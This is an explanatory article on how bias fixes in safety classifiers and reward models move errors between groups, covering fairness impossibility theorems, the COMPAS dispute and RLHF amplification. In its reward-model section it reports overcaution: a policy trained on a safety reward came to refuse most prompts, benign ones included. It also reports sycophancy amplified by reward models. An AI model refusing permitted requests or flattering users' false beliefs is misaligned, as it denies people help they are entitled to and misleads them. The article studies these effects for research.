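# When fixing bias in safety classifiers and reward models moves errors to other groups

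## How safety classifiers and reward models make errors, and where an error can move

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or acceptable. Social media platforms run these classifiers on posts. Companies that offer chatbots run them on user messages and the chatbot's replies, and people call classifiers used this way guardrails. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train a language model. Both kinds of model make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Developers have tried to correct this by changing thresholds, adding constraints to training, rebalancing the data or subtracting a penalty from the score.

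A correction like this can increase errors elsewhere. For example, a filter changed to block fewer harmless posts by Black users might miss more abuse or block more harmless posts by other users. A moved error is one that a fix reduces where intended but increases somewhere else. Distinguishing moved errors from removed ones requires tracking errors beyond those the fix targeted, and the method differs between classifiers and reward models because their outputs differ.

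### From text to decision

A safety classifier takes a piece of text, sometimes with the surrounding conversation, and outputs a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks text that scores above it or sends that text to a human reviewer, and lets the rest through.

Some guardrails output a label instead of a number. The models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator then sets what is in effect a two-setting threshold, counting controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a combined accuracy measure out of 100, the largest model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from the Aegis test set. On prompts from ToxicChat, loose mode does better, scoring 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode. The people who labelled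 the two sets had different ideas of what counts as harmful, so neither setting suits both.

A threshold may also work for one kind of harmful text and fail for another. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot, harmful prompts from one test set received much higher scores than those from another. Adjusting a threshold also only helps if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of acceptable texts, it caught about a tenth as many harmful texts as it did without that limit.

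### Error measures from one table

Take 1,000 invented posts. A classifier has scored each one, and reviewers have then decided which really are harmful.

| Score | Posts | Harmful | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

With the threshold at 50%, the classifier flags the 200 posts in the top two rows.

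- The base rate is the share of a group's posts that really are harmful. Treating all 1,000 as one group, it is 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses: 40 of 200, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful: 160 of 200, or 80%.
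- Calibration is the property that, among posts scored 70%, about 70% are harmful, in each group.

The scores in the table are calibrated for the posts as a whole, but they may not be calibrated for each group. Suppose group A and group B each wrote 50 of the posts that scored 70%, and that 45 of A's are harmful against 25 of B's. Overall, 70% of the posts in that row are still harmful, but the score is too low for A, at 90%, and too high for B, at 50%. B also wrote 25 of the 30 acceptable posts that the classifier flags in that row. Precision also depends on the base rate, so when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier generally cannot equalise precision and both error rates at once.

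Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions, or the reverse. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard rank among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates are less reliable. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, rescaled the confidence of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. This cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but changed none of their decisions, so the same false positives and misses remained.

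Moving the threshold does change decisions, and it is the simplest example of a fix that reduces one kind of error but increases another. The following table gives error counts for the same 1,000 posts.

| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total errors | Total if a miss counts ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 310 | 10 | 320 | 410 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 80 | 440 |
| 80% | 10 | 110 | 120 | 1,110 |

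Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% spares 30 acceptable posts and lets through 70 more harmful ones. The lowest threshold can be the worst of the three or the best, depending on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm (the last column). Hu writes the expected cost per text as (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where π is the base rate, FA is the false positive rate and Miss is the false negative rate. λ, which no experiment can supply, is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

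Real models differ widely in how they trade false flags against missed harmful texts. On about 1,400 texts from seven test sets, half of them harmful, Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of acceptable texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. By the cost formula, OLMo is still the better choice where at most 5% of texts are harmful, because it then has few harmful texts to miss.

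### Speakers and targets

Classifier errors can affect a group in two ways, because its members write posts and other people write posts about them. False positives harm the writers, whose legitimate posts are removed, while false negatives harm the people written about, because abuse of them stays up. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) describes the first harm as censorship and the second as feeling threatened or disrespected. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls them over-moderation and under-moderation and links them to the two error rates in the same way.

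In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrongly flagged a post in which the writer described coming out to their parents as hard and freeing. OLMo-2-7B failed to flag a post that contained no slur but said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Datasets often blur the roles a group can have, such as author or target of a text. *Your fairness may vary* assigns a text to a group if the text mentions religion, race or gender, which does not reveal who wrote it. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, more explicitly define the target group as the one a post is "directed at or about".

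Classifier errors can also harm the same people both as speakers and as targets. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that all five missed too much veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much acceptable content related to the same group. If a platform raised its threshold for flagging posts that mention gay people, it would help them as speakers but probably expose them to more abuse. The average error rate for the group could stay the same.

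Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which posts are harmful. That is hard to establish for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs aimed at their own communities. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is roughly chance. The annotators' judgements also matched poorly with the scores of Perspective API, a toxicity scorer used in much research. It will stay in service only until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A false positive rate for posts like these depends heavily on whose judgement the auditor uses, and recruiting annotators from inside the group does not solve the problem.

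### What a reward model learns

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score that stands in for something like helpfulness or safety. It learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejected Dialects* that little is publicly known about who does most of this labelling.

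The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average loss, −log P(preferred answer beats the other). The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

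Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, treat the reward model as a binary classifier that either ranks the preferred answer in a pair higher or does not, so its success rate can be compared across groups. This is useful but leaves out some differences between the two. Unlike a classifier, a reward model has no threshold, and adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. A preference pair also has no built-in harmful side and acceptable side, so false positives and false negatives have no fixed meaning until an auditor defines two directions of error, such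 as rewarding a needless refusal and rewarding a dangerous reply. Finally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still train different policies, because training responds to the size of the score differences as well as to the ranking.

### Group bias and feature bias

Group bias is a difference in error between groups of people, whether they are the speakers or the people spoken about. Mire and colleagues measured such a difference by testing 17 reward models on the same preference pairs in White Mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American Language. On average, accuracy was about four percentage points lower on the translated pairs.

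A score has feature bias when it depends on a surface trait of the text that is not part of its quality. Length is the best-known example. Lamparth and colleagues also list a confident tone, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and even redundant whitespace. Most of the evidence on correcting reward models concerns feature biases, especially length. It does not necessarily carry over to groups of people, because an experiment showing that a length penalty backfires does not measure effects on Black or gay users.

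Dialect belongs to both categories, since it is a trait of the text and a mark of who wrote it. A reward model's bias on dialect can also be unstable. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that reward models scored isolated words exclusive to African American English higher than words exclusive to standard English, but penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. A fixed bonus for dialect would therefore not correct the bias reliably.

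### Four destinations and a test

Suppose a platform learns that its classifier flags too many acceptable posts in African American English and changes the model to bring that number down. The error could go to any of four places:

1. The other kind of error in the same group. The classifier now misses more of the harmful posts written in that dialect.
2. Another group on the same attribute. It flags more acceptable posts by speakers of other dialects. When a fix closes the gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off, the name for it is levelling down.
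3. An attribute or intersection that nobody targeted. Errors rise for women, say, or for Black women in particular, while the average for Black speakers improves. A change in bias on an untargeted attribute is a spillover.
4. Another feature of the text. The classifier stops relying on dialect and leans harder on swear words or on the names of groups. In reward models, Lamparth and colleagues call the equivalent shift reward bias substitution.

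Testing whether a fix moved errors means counting wrongly flagged posts and missed harmful posts, both in the targeted group and among everyone else, and comparing each count and the total before and after the fix. Suppose the fix spares 20 acceptable posts in the targeted dialect, but misses 5 more harmful posts in it and wrongly flags 10 more posts by other speakers. An audit that counted only wrongly flagged posts in the dialect would find 20 fewer errors, although the fix removed only 5 and moved the other 15.

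The comparison has to include each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them. If one group's false positive rate stays at 10% while another's rises from 5% to 10%, the gap closes but neither group is better off. The comparison also has to state the value of λ used to calculate the total, because a fix that replaces false positives with misses can lower the total at one value and raise it at another. Retraining a model changes some of its errors even if the developer changes nothing on purpose, so a retrained model should be compared with a copy retrained without the fix. Changing only the threshold needs no such control because the model isn't retrained.

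### Why training can make a reward model's errors worse

A filter's error affects only the text it is classifying, and the operator can change the threshold the next day. A reward model scores many answers during training, and the policy shifts towards whatever scores well. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this process can amplify labellers' biases and the reward model's own errors.

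Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose that annotators, choosing between equally good answers, pick the more agreeable one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power β. A policy that was agreeable half the time becomes agreeable 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the annotators, and 88% of the time when β is 5. Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, has a similar effect. With four draws from the same starting policy and answers that otherwise tie, 94% of the chosen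 answers are agreeable.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such tilts in public reward models. They wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimisation amplifies whatever tilt exists, including a tilt towards correcting the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the amplification of bias varies with model capacity, the amount of data and the length of training.

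The Qwen team's report describes a starker case, in which a safety classifier served as the reward. The policy received one point if the classifier judged its output safe and zero otherwise. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Most of those refusals were presumably right, but if the rate covers the whole set, the policy refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the 210 benign ones. This could happen even if the classifier made no errors, because refusing is nearly always safe and the reward measured only safety. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate dropped to 5.3%, while a separate classifier still judged 98.1% of answers safe.

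These experiments measured agreement and refusal, not differences between groups of people. But the formula covers any trait that is either present or absent in an answer, including dialect, so a group bias in the reward could grow in the same way. Testing this would require measuring the bias in a reward model and then training a policy against that model. The reward model's errors would also have to be measured on the texts the policy writes. Auditors usually test a reward model on a fixed set of texts, called the audit distribution, but training exposes it to the policy-induced distribution, the texts a policy writes after being optimised against that reward model. An error that is rare in the fixed set can be common among the answers that training favours.

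## Why error rates and precision cannot all be equal across groups

When two groups have different base rates of harmful posts, a classifier's precision, false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups if it catches some harmful posts and wrongly flags some acceptable ones. Equalising any two of these measures leaves a gap in the third, however good the data or the training method, so some fixes necessarily move an error.

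### The identity that links the measures

Take a group with n posts and a base rate of p. It has pn harmful posts, and the classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision determines how many false positives come with each catch: (1 − precision) / precision. At a precision of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four harmful posts caught. Multiplying the number of catches by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)n acceptable posts gives the false positive rate, FPR:

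FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to analyse tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the identity holds for any yes-or-no classifier. The following example applies it to two invented groups with 1,000 posts each.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
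| Harmful posts caught | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 20 of 900 | 60 of 700 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

An acceptable post from group B is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one from group A, although both groups have the same precision and false negative rate. If the platform lowers B's false positive rate to 2.2% and keeps precision at 80%, it can wrongly flag only about 16 of B's acceptable posts and catch only about 62 harmful ones. B's false negative rate then rises to 79%. The platform wrongly flags 44 fewer acceptable posts but misses 178 more harmful ones.

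The platform could instead flag more of A's acceptable posts until A's rate also reaches 8.6%. It would then wrongly flag 77 of A's posts rather than 20, and A's precision would drop to 51%. Or it could let B's precision rise to 94%. Both error rates would match if the classifier still caught 240 of B's harmful posts but wrongly flagged only 16 acceptable ones. This would require a classifier that is better at telling B's harmful posts from B's acceptable ones, because raising the threshold alone would normally make it miss some of those 240 harmful posts too.

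Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, show the same conflict by holding error rates equal while base rates differ. In their invented parole data, half the women and two-thirds of the men fail on parole, and both error rates are 40% for both sexes. Predictions of failure are then right 60% of the time for women and 75% for men, while predictions of success are right 60% of the time for women and 43% for men. Berk and colleagues then retune the men's predictions until a prediction of success is equally reliable for both sexes. This halves the men's false negative rate to 20% while the women's stays at 40%, so the error rates are no longer equal.

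### The dispute over COMPAS

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in US courts from 1 to 10 for their risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, counting 5 or more as high risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports that among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had low-risk scores. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Its maker, then called Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

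Both descriptions of the data were accurate. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Precision, calculated from the published counts, was about 63% and 59%, respectively. With precision that close and rearrest rates 12 points apart, the error rates had to differ. Chouldechova calculated that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while holding precision at the white level of 59.1%, would require raising their false negative rate to around 70%.

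### Calibrated scores

Chouldechova's identity applies after someone has cut the scores into high and low. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions, given here in terms of posts:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share s of the posts with score s are harmful.
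- Balance for the negative class: acceptable posts have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: harmful posts have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short, and Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a geometric version. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the group's acceptable posts and y the average score of its harmful posts. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

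1 − y = ((1 − p) / p) × x.

Pleiss and colleagues call x the generalised false positive rate and 1 − y the generalised false negative rate, since both would be zero for a perfect score. On a graph of 1 − y against x, every calibrated score for a group lies on a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p) / p. The balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point. If their base rates differ, their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. If their base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the groups can share any point on them.

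The 1,000 scored posts used earlier to define the error measures can serve as a check. Their base rate is 20%, so the slope is 4. The acceptable posts have an average score of 8.35% and the harmful ones 66.6%, so the generalised false negative rate is 33.4%, exactly four times the acceptable posts' average. A second group with a base rate of 10% would have a slope of 9. If its acceptable posts also averaged 8.35%, its harmful posts could average only about 25%.

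Pleiss and colleagues also considered keeping calibration and giving up one of the balance conditions. Groups can then be equal on a single measure, within limits. But if the developer already has the best calibrated classifier available for each group, the only way to achieve this is to make the better-served group's scores worse, which is a form of levelling down. Their method replaces a random share of that group's scores with the group's base rate. Suppose a third group has a base rate of 30% and a generalised false positive rate of 6%. To raise that rate to 8.35%, the developer would have to give about one post in ten, chosen at random, a score of 30% regardless of its content. The group's generalised false negative rate would also rise, from 14% to 19.5%, without benefiting anyone in the other group.

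### What the theorems leave open

A fix can help one group without harming another, because the theorems concern equality between groups and set no minimum number of errors. In the table above, if better training data let the classifier catch the same 240 harmful posts from group B while wrongly flagging 27 acceptable ones instead of 60, B's false positive rate would fall from 8.6% to 3.9%, and A's results would not change. Precision would then be 90% for B and 80% for A, but there would be 33 fewer errors and nobody would be worse off. On the graph, B would move along its line towards the origin. The result on withholding information assumes that no such improvement is available, and a developer can seldom be sure of that.

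Many pairs of criteria are also compatible. A developer who gives up equal precision can equalise both error rates. Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, work out the largest sets of common criteria that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together. Calibrated scores can even produce equal error rates once someone applies a threshold, because calibration does not make precision above the threshold equal. Manish Raghavan, one of the theorem's authors, credits this result to Reich and Vijaykumar in a survey of the debate, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*

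Exact equality is also stricter than most auditors would require. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let precision and both error rates differ slightly between groups, then counted the combinations of whole-percentage values that satisfy the identity for both groups. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many solutions existed wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

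Bell and colleagues derived a formula for the case where accuracy replaces precision. If each measure may differ between groups by up to γ and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can satisfy these constraints is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². With γ at 5 percentage points and ε at 20, that share is 75%.

Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and census data, for selections of people that met the three constraints with no loss of precision. They found some in 14 of the 16 cases in their main results. Both failures involved school exams with low overall base rates, 7% and 11%. The search used the true outcomes, so it showed that such selections exist but did not show that a model could learn to make them. They also proved that splitting groups further, say by race and sex together, never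 shrinks the largest difference in base rates and usually widens it, which leaves fewer solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The two results don't conflict, because theirs describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero, and a tolerance of five points is not that small.

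But a five-point difference can be large when the rate itself is low. In the earlier example, suppose a slightly higher threshold for group B raises its precision to 84% and its false negative rate to 22%. By the identity, B's false positive rate is then 6.4%, against 2.2% for A. The groups are within five points of each other on all three measures, so the classifier passes, but an acceptable post from B is still almost three times as likely to be flagged as one from A. False positive rates in moderation are often only a few per cent. When they are that low, an auditor should look at the ratio between groups as well as the difference.

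### Whether equal false positive rates measure fairness

Some philosophers deny that there is a dilemma, because they think only calibration is relevant to fairness. Long argues this with an example about a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women, and they exclude everyone with a stride above a set length. In Long's invented figures, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men who are, giving false positive rates of 20% and 50%. To equalise the rates, they would have to admit some men with the same stride as women they turned away, although those men and women are equally likely to be too tall. The equivalent on a platform would be to take down one group's posts while leaving up equally risky posts from another group.

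*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) shows that error rates and precision can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. In its example, people in two rooms each have a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has twelve people with a 75% chance and eight with a 12.5% chance. Room B has ten people with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the coins land in line with their chances, ten people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. The algorithm ignores the rooms and nobody could predict better, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates cannot in themselves be unfair. Calibration is the only one of eleven criteria that the example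 does not rule out.

Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them, a point that readers of the theorems often miss. In the example, Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to call.

It is doubtful how far Hedden's argument applies to moderation. In Hedden's example, each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, so no algorithm could have better information. A classifier, however, may mistake acceptable posts in one dialect for harmful ones because it saw little of that dialect in training. The higher false positive rate then results from missing data, which the developer could collect. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and it seems right to treat them that way in an audit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of a reply arguing that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine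 learning systems in use.

Others defend error rates. Hellman, whose view Raghavan summarises, argues that calibration concerns what to believe about someone, whereas fairness concerns what to do to them. A calculation by Chouldechova supports this. If a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, then among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and mild penalties. In content moderation, the penalty is removal of the post. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that breaking calibration is unfair in some contexts and acceptable in others.

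Raghavan finds no consensus among these views, which differ on whether the gap is unfair but not on its size. In the table, writers in group B lose almost four times as large a share of their acceptable posts.

### Base rates taken from biased labels

The argument takes base rates as given, but they are calculated from labels. In the COMPAS data, the label was rearrest, while the outcome of interest was reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the measured gap between the groups' base rates will be larger or smaller than the true gap.

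In moderation, the label is an annotator's judgement. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are actually harmful, but annotators misread 90 of group B's acceptable posts as harmful because of their dialect. B's measured base rate is then 19%, while A's is 10%. Measured against these labels, a classifier that flagged exactly the harmful posts would appear to miss 47% of B's, while one that copied the annotators would appear perfect despite wrongly flagging 10% of B's acceptable posts. The theorems still hold for these labels, but the criteria conflict only because the mislabelling makes the base rates differ.

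This weakens the case for calibration as much as the case for equal error rates, because a score calibrated to the annotators' labels is too high for group B. Raghavan cites work by Blum and Stangl showing that, under certain assumptions about how data become biased, requiring equal error rates can make a classifier more accurate on the true labels. An auditor can't check those assumptions using the biased labels alone and needs a second source of judgement. For reclaimed slurs, however, Chance and colleagues found that even annotators from inside the group barely agree with each other.

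### Accuracy within preference pairs

These theorems concern classifiers and risk scores. Applying them to reward models is an inference from the definitions that no experiment has confirmed, and it depends on what counts as a base rate.

To ease the conflict in classifiers, Beigang recommends that auditors compare groups on matched datasets, in which the groups' cases resemble each other. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, by Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, examines that argument. Preference pairs remove the difference in base rates altogether if the two answers are in random order and the label is "the person preferred the first answer", because that label is true half the time in every group, whatever the group's members like.

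A group's error rate within pairs then determines all three measures. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of a pair does not change which answer it ranks higher. If it ranks the wrong answer higher in 20% of a group's pairs, its false positive and false negative rates are both 20% and its precision is 80%. These values satisfy the identity with p at one half, since 20% = 1 × (20/80) × 80%. Groups with equal accuracy within pairs therefore have equal values on all three measures. Calibrated probabilities create no conflict, because equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the theorem.

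So the theorems do not rule out constraining accuracy within pairs to be equal across groups, as Choi and colleagues propose. They also do not explain the accuracy gap between dialects that Mire and colleagues found. But the problem in Hedden's rooms can arise here too. If one group's pairs are closer calls, accuracy can be lower for that group even with ideal scores, and the developer may then be able to equalise it only by making the other group's scores worse.

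### Cut-offs and comparisons across groups

The conflict returns when someone uses the scores for anything other than ranking two answers from the same group. If a developer discards all answers that score below a cut-off, each answer is either good enough or not, and the share that is good enough can differ between groups. Chouldechova's identity then applies exactly as it does to posts. The Qwen team's safe-or-unsafe reward was a cut-off of this kind.

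Ranking can also fail between groups while working perfectly inside them. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers to the same prompt:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English | 3 | 1 |
| Dialect | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The model ranks both same-dialect pairs correctly, by two points each. But the bad answer in standard English scores higher than the good answer in dialect, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to avoid the dialect. If no training pair mixed the two dialects, the problem would not show up in the loss, because subtracting 2.5 points from every dialect answer leaves the score difference within each pair unchanged. An audit that used only same-dialect pairs would not detect it either.

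*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed a measure for this kind of failure, called xAUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. xAUC is the same probability when the positive case comes from one group and the negative case from the other. In the table above, AUC is 1 within each dialect, while xAUC is 1 for good answers in standard English and 0 for good answers in dialect.

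Kallus and Zhou trained a score on the COMPAS data, with higher scores for defendants less likely to reoffend. It was well calibrated in each group, and AUC was similar, at 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. Comparisons across groups were much less even. In 60% of comparisons, a Black defendant who did not reoffend scored higher than a white defendant who committed a violent offence. With the races swapped, the figure was 81%. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) defines a related measure, pairwise ranking fairness, which compares positive cases from one group with negative cases from everyone. Kallus and Zhou's results for this measure were 0.698 for Black defendants and 0.781 for white defendants.

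Kallus and Zhou nearly closed the gap between the two xAUC figures by rescaling one group's scores. The figures became 0.724 and 0.716, while AUC for the whole population fell modestly, from 0.743 to 0.730. Rescaling preserves the order within each group but loses the original scores' calibration, and it requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

Whether a gap like this matters for a reward model depends on how the developer uses the scores. If all the answers to each prompt come from one group, an offset between groups doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares answers to a single prompt. It also cancels out in the ideal training formula, which rescales probabilities within each prompt. The offset does matter if the developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth, or if a single prompt has answers in both dialects, as in the table.

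### Groups that want different answers

So far, each pair has had one better answer. People can also disagree about which answer is better, which creates a conflict between groups that doesn't depend on base rates. Suppose 90% of group A prefers answer 1 and 90% of group B prefers answer 2. A reward model that scores answer 1 higher agrees with 90% of A and 10% of B. One that scores answer 2 higher agrees with 10% of A and 90% of B. If the scores tie and a coin decides, the model agrees with 50% of each. If answer 1 wins with probability q, agreement is 10% + 80% × q with group A and 90% − 80% × q with group B. The two add up to 100%, so raising agreement with one group lowers agreement with the other by the same amount.

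Standard training settles disagreements in favour of the group that supplies more labels. If 80% of the labels come from group A, answer 1 wins 74% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a lead of log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points. The reward model then agrees with 74% of all labels but only 10% of B's. Forcing equal agreement with both groups would lower overall agreement to 50%. Optimisation increases the majority's advantage. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would give answer 1 in 74% of cases when β is 1, and in 99.5% when β is 5.

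Real groups presumably agree on most pairs, which limits the harm. Suppose A and B disagree in this way on one pair in ten, and 90% of each group prefers the same answer on the other nine. A model that picks A's preferred answer on the disputed pairs agrees with A's labels 90% of the time and with B's 82% of the time. If it picks at random on those pairs, it agrees with both groups' labels 86% of the time. Closing the gap therefore lowers agreement with A by the same four points that it adds for B. An audit of average accuracy cannot distinguish this kind of gap from one caused by poor modelling of B's language, so the auditor would have to find the disputed pairs and report on them separately.

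The conflict depends on the reward model giving each answer only one score. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their proof that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of being a positive case, whichever group they belong to. Groups with opposite preferences break that assumption, and the remedy is to give the reward model the user's group or stated preferences as input. The model could then agree with 90% of A and 90% of B at once, but it would have to obtain or infer that information, and it would still be wrong for the 10% of each group who disagree with the rest. This remedy would not help when one answer has to serve everybody, as when a company decides whether its chatbot may repeat a slur.

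## Equalising errors with thresholds or training constraints

A developer who gives up equal precision can still equalise error rates between groups in two standard ways. One is to set a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. The other is to add a constraint or penalty on the gap in error rates during training. Both methods can close the gap, but only by exchanging one kind of error for another, unless the classifier also gets better at telling harmful posts from acceptable ones.

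### One threshold per group

A hypothetical classifier scores posts about two groups, A and B. Acceptable posts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 in both groups. Harmful posts average 2 in group A but only 1.2 in group B, perhaps because the training data had few examples of the insults aimed at B. Every standard deviation is 1, and the classifier flags any post that scores above 1.

The false positive rate is 15.9% in both groups. For group A, the threshold is one standard deviation below the mean score of harmful posts, so the classifier misses 15.9% of them. For group B, the threshold is only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier misses 42.1% of harmful posts.

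The table shows four ways to equalise the miss rates. For the last column, we assume 1,000 posts about each group, 100 of them harmful, and count each miss as equal to nine false alarms.

| Change | Thresholds (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | False negative rate (A, B) | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 1 | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9%, 42.1% | 807 |
| Raise A's threshold | 1.8, 1 | 3.6%, 15.9% | 42.1%, 42.1% | 932 |
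| Lower B's threshold | 1, 0.2 | 15.9%, 42.1% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 807 |
| Move both, at the lowest cost | 1.18, 0.38 | 11.9%, 35.2% | 20.6%, 20.6% | 795 |
| Separate B's posts as well as A's | 1, 1 | 15.9%, 15.9% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 571 |

Raising A's threshold is levelling down, because the classifier misses 26 more harmful posts about A and nobody in group B is better off. It also wrongly flags 111 fewer acceptable posts about A. That would be worth it if a miss were no worse than four false alarms, but then B's threshold should go up as well.

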